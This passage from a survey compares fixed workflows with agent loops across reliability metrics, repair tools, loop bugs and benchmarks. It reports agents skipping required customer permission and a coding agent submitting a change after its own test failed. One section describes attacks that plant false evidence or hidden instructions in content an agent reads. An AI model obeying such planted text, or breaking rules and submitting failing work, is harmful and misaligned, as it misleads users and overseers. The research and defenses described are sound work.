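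Yang and Zhu also consider how to divide a limited number of output tokens among the steps of a serial workflow. In their model, longer output makes each step more reliable, with diminishing returns, and some steps improve faster than others. The best division gives more tokens to the steps that improve slowly. In their example, five steps share 12,000 tokens, and the formula gives about 4,200 to the slowest-improving step and 1,300 to the fastest. If reasoning effort isn't a limit, the workflow's reliability is then 0.74, compared with 0.61 for an equal split. Giving the most tokens to the slowest-improving step is sensible, but the exact figures depend on an assumed curve that Yang and Zhu didn't fit to measurements of real models. Longer output also doesn't always make a model more accurate.

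### Success on every run

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency, along with a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows the company's written rules, and uses tools to read or change a database. The run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state and the agent has given the customer all the required information.

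Their measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

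Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, a success rate of 0.75. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 because, with only two failures, any four runs include a success. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives about 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because the success rate comes from a small sample.

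The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who can test four versions of a program needs only one that works, so pass@4 is appropriate. Each bank customer gets one run, and a failure affects a real account, so the bank should care more about pass^k.

Pass^k also shows whether an agent tends to fail the same tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on three quarters of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has a 75% chance of success on every task. Both average 75%, but pass^4 is 75% for the first agent and 32% for the second. A developer could send the tasks the first agent fails to a person, but couldn't pick out such tasks for the second. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency separately by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio would be 1 for the first agent and 0.56 for the second.

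### Results on customer-service tasks

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, who words each conversation differently.

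The banking tasks that Shi and colleagues added in March 2026 are much harder. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, which also mention 51 tools that aren't on its initial list. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead. GPT-5.2 had the best average success rate, 25.5%, and no system had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Even when the researchers put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

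Newer models do better. *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists Qwen3.8 Max first on the current version of the banking tasks with 51.3%, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score has about doubled, although differences in test settings could account for some of the change. These scores don't measure how often a model would succeed four times in a row.

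The benchmark's telecom tasks are nearly solved, with a top score of 99.1% in tests by Artificial Analysis. With an average this high, results must also be fairly consistent across runs. If 99.1% is the true average, pass^4 (the chance of succeeding at a task in all four runs) must be at least 96%, even if the failures are spread over as many tasks as possible.

But an agent can reach the correct end state without following the rules. In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a ReAct agent with the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and also checked each trajectory against the company's written rules.

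| Domain | Task completed | Rules followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 87.6% | 95.6% | 83.7% |
| Airline | 81.6% | 87.8% | 71.6% |
| Telecom | 99.1% | 63.7% | 63.1% |

In one airline run, a customer wanted to change the name on a booking. The agent asked whether the passenger's date of birth was still correct, the customer said yes, and the agent changed the booking. The change was correct, but the agent broke the rules by not getting explicit permission for it. When *XFlow* added code that blocked such actions until the required steps were done, the telecom agent followed the rules in every run. A developer who checked only whether tasks were completed would have seen almost no problem.

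### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Repeated runs on identical tasks test only one kind of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran several other tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

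| Test | Procedure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Five runs per task, at temperature zero where possible | Models often succeed on one run and fail on another |
| Reworded requests | Five versions of each request with the same meaning | Accuracy depends on the wording for many models |
| Broken tools | Tool, login and connection failures with 20% probability | Most models keep nearly all their accuracy |
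| Changed environment | Different names and formats for tools and data | Most models keep nearly all their accuracy |
| Confidence | The agent rates its own answer afterward | Ratings match average accuracy better in recent models, but don't always separate right answers from wrong ones |

Surprisingly, a broken tool causes less trouble than a reworded request. This may be because a broken tool returns a visible error, so the model can try again, while a misunderstood request usually produces no error message. The tests cover only some of the changes a deployed agent might meet, and weaker models may cope less well, as OctoTools' losses from failed calls with Qwen2.5-7B suggest.

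Unlike these tests, the τ-trait benchmark varies the customer's behavior by giving simulated customers different personalities in 218 tasks, including some from telecom and telehealth. *CAST* (2026) uses it to train and test agents.

The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in different orders. This may not affect the final answer, but it makes a system harder to audit. On GAIA, cost also became less predictable as tasks got harder, because some models responded by taking many more actions.

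Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so it doesn't directly include accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Part of the gap comes from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task, the consistency score for that task is (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. A model that improves from solving a task in none of five runs to solving it in three becomes more useful, yet its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04. This may be one reason small models often scored as well as large ones. Another reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is that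 larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most models' robustness scores for broken tools and changed environments are also already near the maximum, so they have little room to improve. Progress would look faster if measured by pass^k. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 50% to 90%, pass^4 rises from 6% to 66%. Reliability has therefore improved for someone who needs correct results every time, but it still lags behind the average success rate. The consistency formula doesn't affect the study's evidence that models remain sensitive to wording and often can't tell when they are wrong.

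### Bad results passed onward in a fixed workflow

A fixed workflow usually runs the next step even if the previous one produced a bad result. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that plans a summer trip to Iceland. In one run, an early step that splits the request into subtasks left out the season and the hotel. The later steps used this incomplete list, so the final itinerary had no hotel and included activities unsuitable for summer, although the steps that wrote it may have worked as intended.

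Finding the cause of such a failure is difficult because the symptom appears far from the mistake. Ma and colleagues built a system called FlowFixer that searches for the cause and repairs the workflow:

1. A language model writes testable statements about what each step should produce. In the Iceland example, the subtasks must mention the season and include a hotel.
2. Code checks these statements against the recorded outputs.
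3. The system gives each step a suspicion score. A step scores higher if it violates more statements, and also if it comes earlier, since its errors can affect more of the later steps.
4. The model assigns the most suspicious step one of 16 causes, such as a poor prompt, a missing input check or a bad condition.
5. The model proposes a repair that fits the cause, and a quick check rejects proposals that would clearly fail.
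6. Code runs the repaired workflow on the original input. If it still fails, the system tries again until it reaches its limit.

A question-answering workflow crashed when users entered very long or badly formatted questions. FlowFixer first added a step to validate the input but left the next step connected to the unvalidated text. The quick check rejected this version without running it, and the second version worked.

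Ma and colleagues tested FlowFixer on 443 recorded failures whose causes specialists had already labeled. The failures came from three workflow-building platforms, Dify, Coze and n8n. The next table compares FlowFixer with some of the other methods in the study.

| Method | Right step identified | Workflow repaired |
|---|---|---|
| FlowFixer | 84.4% | 71.3% |
| DoVer, which changes steps and reruns them | 79.6% | Not applicable |
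| ReCreate, which revises an agent from its past runs | 70.9% | 59.4% |
| SWE-agent, a general coding agent | 51.9% | 43.7% |

When FlowFixer found the right step, it also identified the right cause 87.9% of the time. It got both right in about 74% of all failures. Its repair rate fell to 47.0% without the testable statements and the standard record format they rely on, so looking at each step's output separately helped.

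The repair rate probably overstates how many workflows work well after repair. A repair counted as successful if the workflow then ran correctly on the original test input, so a change could make the workflow handle the Iceland trip but fail on another trip it had handled before. Developers could catch such failures by also running each repaired workflow on inputs that worked before.

Almost half of the repairs changed steps that call a language model or an agent, and a fifth changed steps made of ordinary code or templates. Only 7% changed connections to tools. Developers can prevent some of these failures by putting a simple check between steps. Such a check could have stopped the Iceland workflow when the list of subtasks had no hotel in it, but only if the developer had thought to check for one.

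### Loops that wander, repeat or stop early

An agent loop can respond to a strange result by trying something else, but it can also waste time. Shi and colleagues found that some models stuck to an early guess about what a customer wanted, while others switched between unfocused searches. When they could search the documents with terminal commands, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed similar shares of the banking tasks, but GPT-5.2 used 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long.

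Some agent loops have nothing to stop them. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops. Their tool, IAL-Scan, traces cycles of model calls, tool calls and retries, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. It reported 74 possible endless loops. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

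| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the process without a limit | 7 |
| Other feedback between agents or evaluators | 5 |

One project's code asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can read the answer. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of producing a readable plan, the chance of needing more than ten attempts is one in ten billion. But if something in a user's request makes the model return an unreadable plan every time, the loop never ends. Retries in a chain also fail when the cause of the error stays the same from one attempt to the next.

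Another project, an assistant from the chipmaker Nvidia, handles an empty answer from the model by adding a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. Each failed attempt lengthens the conversation, so later calls cost more and the context may eventually fill up.

An agent limited to ten steps per run can still run forever if an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer. Hou and colleagues note that popular frameworks offer step limits, but that developers leave them out, switch them off or apply them to only part of the cycle.

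Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed case, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan finds only missing limits that are visible in the code, and it can miss some of those. It can't detect an agent that keeps searching without making progress. A confirmed case means the code allows an endless loop, whether or not anyone has seen one happen. Several patterns, including unlimited retries, can also occur in a fixed workflow.

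A step limit caps costs, but it doesn't make the answer correct or keep an agent from stopping too soon, as DEFAME sometimes did. *XFlow* describes a coding agent that also stopped too soon while fixing a login form in Django, a web framework. The agent edited the right part of the code but turned a number into text, then submitted the change even though its own test had failed. When the developers added a rule that blocked submission until a test passed, the agent tried again, kept the number as it was and solved the task.

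### Hostile content in tool results

People can also cause errors on purpose by planting content for an agent to find. A survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describes attacks that add false evidence to a document collection, push reliable sources down the search results, or hide instructions in text that the model will read. Such instructions can work because the model receives its task and the outside content in the same context. Any system that searches the web is exposed, but an attacker can influence more in an agent loop, where a planted page can also affect which tool the agent uses next or what it stores. Repeated runs offer little protection if they all find the same page. Among other defenses, Wei and colleagues recommend tracking where evidence comes from, securing tools, checking the agent's memory, and testing the whole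 system under attack, because a stronger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

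## Fixed workflows and agent loops compared on the same tasks

Researchers have to run both designs with the same model to find out which is more accurate on a given task. DEFAME compares them on fact-checking, where the fixed schedule of tools scored less than two points below the version in which the model chose its actions. The gap is often larger on other tasks, and the same design doesn't always score higher.

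### Nineteen tasks with the same model and tools

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison. The researchers, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, built fixed workflows for 19 tasks, including scheduling meetings, solving murder mysteries, calculating medical scores and serving retail customers, then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop. Every version ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025.

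Many of the tools are "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary functions but pass one part of the problem to a language model in a separate call. In a murder mystery, such a tool might check one suspect's alibi without receiving the rest of the story. In the workflow, a Python program calls the tools in an order that a researcher chose. In the ReAct version, the model receives a description of the task and picks each call itself. A direct-prompting version uses the same description.

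The table shows the share of correct answers and the cost per 100 items for five of the tasks.

| Task | Workflow | ReAct | Direct | Workflow cost | ReAct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about financial tables) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Tax (US income tax from completed forms) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| MedAgentBench (tasks in a patient-record system) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
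| Date Understanding (working out a date from a description) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflow was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, and ReAct was more accurate on the other seven. The workflow was cheaper on all 19, although on MedAgentBench it saved only a cent. Kumar and colleagues observe that ReAct's tool calls often failed because of errors in syntax or content. ReAct's costs were also hard to control, and a few badly planned experiments cost hundreds of dollars.

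FinQA and Tax together account for just over half of the average lead, and without them the averages are 0.64 and 0.60. ReAct never won by more than 0.09, and some of its wins could easily be due to chance. On τ-bench retail, it led by two of the 54 test cases.

On FinQA, ReAct scored 0.32 with tools, while the same model answering directly without them scored 0.62. A developer who saw such an odd result would normally check the loop for a fault before concluding that agents are bad at reading financial tables.

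### How much of the lead comes from tuning

The workflows received much more preparation than the ReAct loop. Over about six weeks, each researcher built and tuned systems for one to three sets of tasks, checking their changes on validation examples. The ReAct loop used a default prompt that the software assembled from the task's description. The loop had the tuned tools but none of what the researchers had learned about using them, such as which facts to extract first or which result to pass to which tool.

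Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the ReAct version removes exactly the information contained in the workflow. The experiment therefore measures the value of having a tuned procedure, written as code, over having no procedure at all. They never gave ReAct the same procedure as written instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the value of fixing the order of the steps.

Prompts that the researchers wrote and tuned by hand raised the accuracy of direct prompting from 0.47 to 0.56, the same as ReAct's, at a cost of $0.46 per 100 items. This gain is slightly larger than the workflow's lead over ReAct. Much of it came from instructions that suggested a procedure for the model to follow. Without them, average accuracy was 0.50.

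The tuned prompts beat the workflow on nine of the 19 tasks. They failed on MedAgentBench and τ-bench retail, where the model has to read or change records that it can reach only through tools. On the other 17 tasks, they averaged 0.62 and the workflows 0.63. So for many of these tasks, a developer could get most of the workflow's benefit from a good prompt. Clear exceptions include calculating airline baggage fees, where the workflow scored 0.98 and the tuned prompt 0.46.

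The tools may also have suited the workflow better than the loop. On eight tasks, Kumar and colleagues replaced the hand-built pseudo-tools with ones that a model had derived from recorded runs. ReAct's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost matching the hand-built workflow's 0.55, but its cost rose from $1.15 to $11.17 per 100 items, mostly because of one task. They also had models write the workflows, which raised accuracy further.

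In another version, which falls between the two designs, the model writes a complete program of tool calls for each question, and code runs it without letting the model revise the plan. This version averaged 0.49, below ReAct, and on τ-bench retail it scored 0.15 against ReAct's 0.56. A customer's answers can change what the agent should do next, so a plan written in advance suits this task poorly. On Tax, however, the complete program scored 0.43 and ReAct 0.15. All the information is available at the start of a tax calculation, so replanning after every step has little benefit and creates more chances for mistakes.

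### More detailed instructions for an agent

*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested the effect of instructions by keeping the agent loop and changing only the brief. An agent running GPT-4o carried out 12 tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do, such as adding up a client's assets or preparing a tax summary. It had to find files, do calculations and deliver the result through simulated office software.

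Each task had a short brief, which mainly described the desired outcome, and a prescriptive brief, which also specified the sources, the steps, and the output's format and location. For example, the prescriptive brief for comparing a trust's beneficiaries in two records listed these steps: find the trust's identifier, read the percentages in the client database, read those in the trust deed, match the names, and write the differences to a file.

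| Brief | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 of 49 (49.0%) | 2 of 12 | 10.8 | $0.137 |
| Prescriptive | 34 of 49 (69.4%) | 4 of 12 | 12.3 | $0.124 |

The prescriptive briefs helped most with analysis tasks, where the share of checkpoints passed rose from about 57% to 82%. The share stayed at about 36% on tasks that also required the agent to send messages, arrange meetings or update other systems. On those tasks, the agent often failed to log in or deliver its work, and clearer instructions didn't solve that.

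Some of the improvement came from easier access to the data, because the prescriptive briefs told the agent to read local copies of files and it had fewer failed logins. When the task was to add up a client's assets, the agent with the short brief never opened the three files it needed and passed one of five checkpoints, while the agent with the prescriptive brief passed all five. The study is also small and used one model from 2024, but it suggests that part of the workflow's advantage in Kumar and colleagues' experiment would disappear if the ReAct prompt contained the same procedure. Anthropic's 2026 advice to try a pipeline first as a single agent, with the steps in its prompt, relies on the same idea.

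### An agent loop that won, at 80 times the tokens

Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues (2026), in *AVDA*, found the opposite ranking at Microsoft. Their task was to write detection rules, which are programs that search a company's activity logs for signs of a cyberattack. They took 92 rules already in use, gave a model a description of each and compared the rule it wrote with the original. They tested three designs:

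- Single call: the model writes the rule from the description alone.
- Sequential: the model extracts key facts from the description, code searches for ten similar rules and retrieves the full text of the top three, and the model writes the new rule using them as examples.
- Agent loop: the model works in a ReAct loop with ten tools for searching existing rules and looking up how the logs are organized. It can take up to 150 rounds.

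Every design ran on 11 OpenAI models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, which produced 5,796 rules. Scores range from 0 to 1 and depend mostly on whether another model judged that the rule matched the original on ten points.

| Design | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Tokens, relative to a single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.375 | 0.328 | 0.160 | 1 |
| Sequential | 0.388 | 0.356 | 0.150 | About 2 |
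| Agent loop | 0.447 | 0.419 | 0.180 | About 80 |

Bulut and colleagues recommend the sequential workflow for routine rules because it reaches 87% of the agent loop's score with a fortieth of the tokens. But the single call reaches 84% of the loop's score, so retrieving examples in a fixed order added very little.

The loop also had more tools than the sequential workflow, which could only search for similar rules and read them, so the loop's lead isn't due only to letting the model choose the order. But the extra tools are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the tools for looking up log formats covered just two of the five platforms, and the loop scored above the average of the three designs on all five.

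The loop mainly helped with facts that the model could look up. Across all designs, 62% of rules used the right software libraries and 32% used the right data source, compared with 73% and 43% in the loop. The logic matched the original in about 18% of rules in both cases. Even in the loop, only 11% reproduced the original's exclusions, which prevent false alarms by ignoring activity known to be harmless. Exclusions can depend on things an engineer knows but nobody wrote down, such as that a certain server scans the network every night, and no tool can retrieve these.

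Bulut and colleagues attribute the loop's larger standard deviation partly to randomness that builds up over many turns. The standard deviation can't show this, because it was calculated across 92 rules and many models and settings rather than across repeated runs of the same task. It is also a similar share of the mean in all three designs, between 39% and 43%. Token use is less predictable in the loop, where a few runs used far more tokens than the rest.

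Nobody ran the generated rules on real or simulated attacks. The scores measure similarity to a human-written rule, so a rule that caught the same attack in a different way could score badly. Security experts rated how much work the rules for 22 of the 92 descriptions still needed, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (rank correlation 0.64). The automatic scores are therefore good enough to compare designs on average, but they don't show that any particular rule would work.

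### Software repair since 2024

For repairing software, the best open-source system in mid-2024 was a fixed workflow. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, tested theirs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems that users had reported in Python projects. A system gets the report and the project's code and must produce a patch, or set of changes, that fixes the problem. Their workflow has three phases:

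1. Localization: the model reads a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones, and a search for code similar to the report adds others. The model then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit.
2. Repair: the model writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. Validation: the model writes tests meant to reproduce the problem, and code runs them on the original project to choose one that does. Code then runs this test and the project's existing tests on each candidate and submits the patch that ranks highest.

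Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 problems, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 each. No open-source agent fixed more. OpenAI used Agentless to report the coding results of GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1.

Xia and colleagues gave three reasons why agents did worse. Developers had put complicated tool interfaces between the model and the code, and the model often misused them. The model could choose from a huge range of actions and strayed from the task, sometimes over 30 or 40 turns. It was also bad at recognizing misleading information, so one wrong step affected every later step. The first reason is about how developers built agents, while the other two are about the models of the time.

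Developers have since removed much of the complicated interface. Researchers now commonly compare models on coding tasks using mini-SWE-agent, which is a very simple loop. As *ProgramBench* (2026) describes it, the model writes a shell command on each turn and code runs it, with no specially designed tools. The model can search files, edit them and run tests with the same commands a programmer would use.

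Recent models can also work for much longer in such a loop. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) evaluated dozens of models with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the same benchmark, and allowed each run up to 250 steps. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent performs strongly on this subset, and *SWE-Doctor* (2026) still treats the agent as a strong baseline for newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

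More elaborate loops don't necessarily do better. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks in software that runs AI models, compared mini-SWE-agent with the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Company's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

With three runs per task, these gaps amount to 3 and 9 of 159 runs, so the simple loop is at least competitive.

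A loop can still be badly suited to its task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54% of 50 software problems with SWE-agent, an agent built for such work, and 6% with a general-purpose agent at the same reasoning setting. A researcher who had compared Agentless only with the general-purpose agent would have reached a very misleading conclusion about agents.

None of these newer comparisons includes Agentless running on the same models. They show that a simple loop became strong enough to be the usual choice, but not whether a fixed workflow would now fall behind, or by how much. There is a structural reason to expect a gap on harder problems, because Agentless-style workflows struggle when a repair needs several rounds of changes, each building on the last, according to *Kimi-Dev* (2025). The fixed stages are still useful in training, as the same paper found that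 learning them first made later training in an agent loop more stable and efficient.

Software repair also suits agent loops unusually well because the model can run a test after each change and get a clear result within seconds. Few of the tasks in Kumar and colleagues' study offer feedback this clear and fast, which may be one reason the two lines of work suggest different conclusions.

### Whether stronger models change the result

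If fixed workflows mainly make up for poor planning by the model, their advantage should shrink as models improve. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Embodied Agents Take Control* on a navigation task in which the model follows written directions to steer a simulated robot through a building. An attempt succeeds if the robot stops close enough to the goal.

In the agent loop, the model has one tool that returns the current camera view and another that carries out a short series of moves. The researchers compared this loop with two fixed workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, in which code decides when to query the model and how to use its answers. Both also use waypoints, which are possible next positions proposed by a separately trained module. In another test, they put SmartWay's waypoint module into the agent loop and let the model move only by picking a waypoint.

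The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on the same 100 routes.

| Model | Agent loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Agent loop with waypoints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40 | 38 | 41 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 49 | 54 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57 | 45 | 58 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | 52 | 61 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 59 | 72 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 65 | 69 | 84 |
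| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 62 | 62 | 81 |

The two workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, do slightly better than the basic loop with GPT-5.5 but 13 to 21 points worse with the two Claude models. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 raises the loop's score by 37 points, SmartWay's by 13 and O2C-Nav's by 8. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the loop makes better use of stronger models.

The results with waypoints suggest a different explanation for the reversal. With the waypoint module, the loop beats SmartWay by 18 points with GPT-5.5, 28 with GPT-5.6 and 19 with each of the Claude models. This lead is large with every model and doesn't grow steadily with model strength, so the workflows' small advantage with GPT-5.5 probably came from the module, not the fixed order. GPT-5.5 needed the module's help to choose where to move, while the strongest models navigated just as well without it.

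Most of the workflow and waypoint scores come from a single run of 100 routes, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5.6 used a lower reasoning setting in the waypoint test, and the designs handled the model's context differently. When the researchers replaced the vendors' agent software with mini-SWE-agent, most scores changed only moderately, but GPT-6 Sol fell from 70% to 62%, almost level with O2C-Nav. GPT-5.5 is a capable model, so the results don't show how a much weaker model would do in the two workflows.

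Zhou and colleagues also tested how much freedom helps by letting the model choose between the waypoints and its ordinary moves.

| Model | Ordinary moves only | Waypoints only | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | 69% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 70% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 81% | 83% |

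The weakest of these models did best when it had to use waypoints. Two of the stronger ones gained about eight points when they could choose whether to use them, and the other two changed little. A developer with a useful but imperfect tool might therefore require a weaker model to use it and make it optional for a stronger one.

AVDA's results also suggest that better reasoning favors the loop. Bulut and colleagues report average scores for the loop and for all three designs at each level of reasoning effort, which imply that the loop led the average of the other two by about 0.04 at low effort, 0.08 at medium and 0.09 at high. The comparison isn't perfectly even because one model ran only at high effort. They also found that smaller models struggled to follow complex instructions in the loop as the context grew longer.

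A weak model doesn't always benefit from a workflow, though. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on questions about long documents, both as a single agent and in a workflow of several agents that a model had designed.

| Questions | Single agent | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 48.0% | 40.5% |
| DocFinQA | 38.0% | 33.0% |
| Harder version of MMLongBench-Doc | 12.3% | 51.6% |

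On the two existing sets, the workflow made results worse. On the harder version, it was more than four times as accurate. The size of that gap may partly reflect how the researchers made the questions harder, since they were looking for tasks that a single agent can't already solve. But the reversal with the same model shows that a model's strength matters only relative to the task, since a workflow can hurt on questions the model can handle alone and still help on ones it can't.

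### What companies were using in 2025

Companies that deploy agents have mostly chosen fixed structures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams, 14 with systems in production and six with pilots that served real users, and on 86 survey responses from developers about deployed systems. The work ran from April to November 2025.

Of the 20 teams, 16 used predefined workflows. Only one allowed unconstrained exploration, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Some workflows had more than 20 subtasks. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. An agent with a low step limit can still choose every step itself, so a low limit doesn't imply a fixed workflow.

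Many of these systems combine a fixed workflow with an agent. One team's software helps medical staff get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but an agent decides how to complete each step.

The teams said they chose this structure because it made the system easier to control and let experts check its work. Reliability was their main difficulty, and they dealt with it by limiting what the system could do. Some let the agent read data but not change it, and others required a person to approve important steps. These are good reasons to use a fixed workflow even if an agent loop would be somewhat more accurate on average, since a company may prefer a system that fails in familiar ways and at points where someone is checking.

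But the teams' choices don't show that workflows performed better. Three quarters of those interviewed evaluated their systems without a benchmark, relying on user feedback and on trials of different versions with real users. In the survey, only 39% had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Pan and colleagues don't report how many had tried the same task with both a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent.

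Tuning can also make it harder to switch to a newer model. Some teams reported that they had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke the system, and they kept the old model running alongside the new one. Kumar and colleagues tuned and tested their hand-built workflows with a single model, so those workflows could have the same problem.

The sample isn't representative of all companies. Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional networks and expanded from there, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each design is. The systems ran on the models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Zhou and colleagues' strongest results for agent loops come from models released after the interviews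 ended, so the 16 teams may since have had reason to reconsider.

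## Workflows that are written, learned or revised by a model

Kumar and colleagues built and tuned the workflows for their 19 tasks by hand. A language model can do much of this work by writing one plan for a whole class of tasks, writing a new plan for each input, or revising its plan during the run. Developers have more time to read and test a plan written early, but a later plan can use what the system has learned about the case. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods across this range.

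### One plan for a whole class of tasks

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a model design question-answering systems by programming them. They call the approach ADAS and the resulting programs agents, although the code usually fixes the order of the model calls. Their method, Meta Agent Search, works as follows:

1. An archive starts with known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting and a debate between models.
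2. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design and writes it as a Python function. It then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. Code tests the function on validation questions. If it crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. Code adds the function and its score to the archive, and the next round begins. The search runs for 25 or 30 rounds.

On a set of grid puzzles, the third round produced a design in which a model writes several answers, refines them and combines the best. Many later designs built on it.

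The next table compares the best of seven hand-designed methods with the best design from the search. All of them ran on GPT-3.5.

| Benchmark | Hand-designed | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading, F1) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The gains on reading and math are large, but the other two gains could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, however its calls were arranged. They tested the method only on single questions and answers, so the results don't show that it can design a system for long tasks that use tools.

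The archive is supposed to help the model build on earlier designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this on the same four benchmarks by changing what the model reads before it writes each design. The table gives average scores on new questions.

| What the model reads | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: no search, best of the seven starting designs | 49.0 |
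| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

Showing the model the whole archive of designs worked worse than showing it none of the designs the search had found. Showing it the best designs so far, which El and colleagues favor, did no better on new questions than showing it only the starting designs. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing many designs and keeping the best one.

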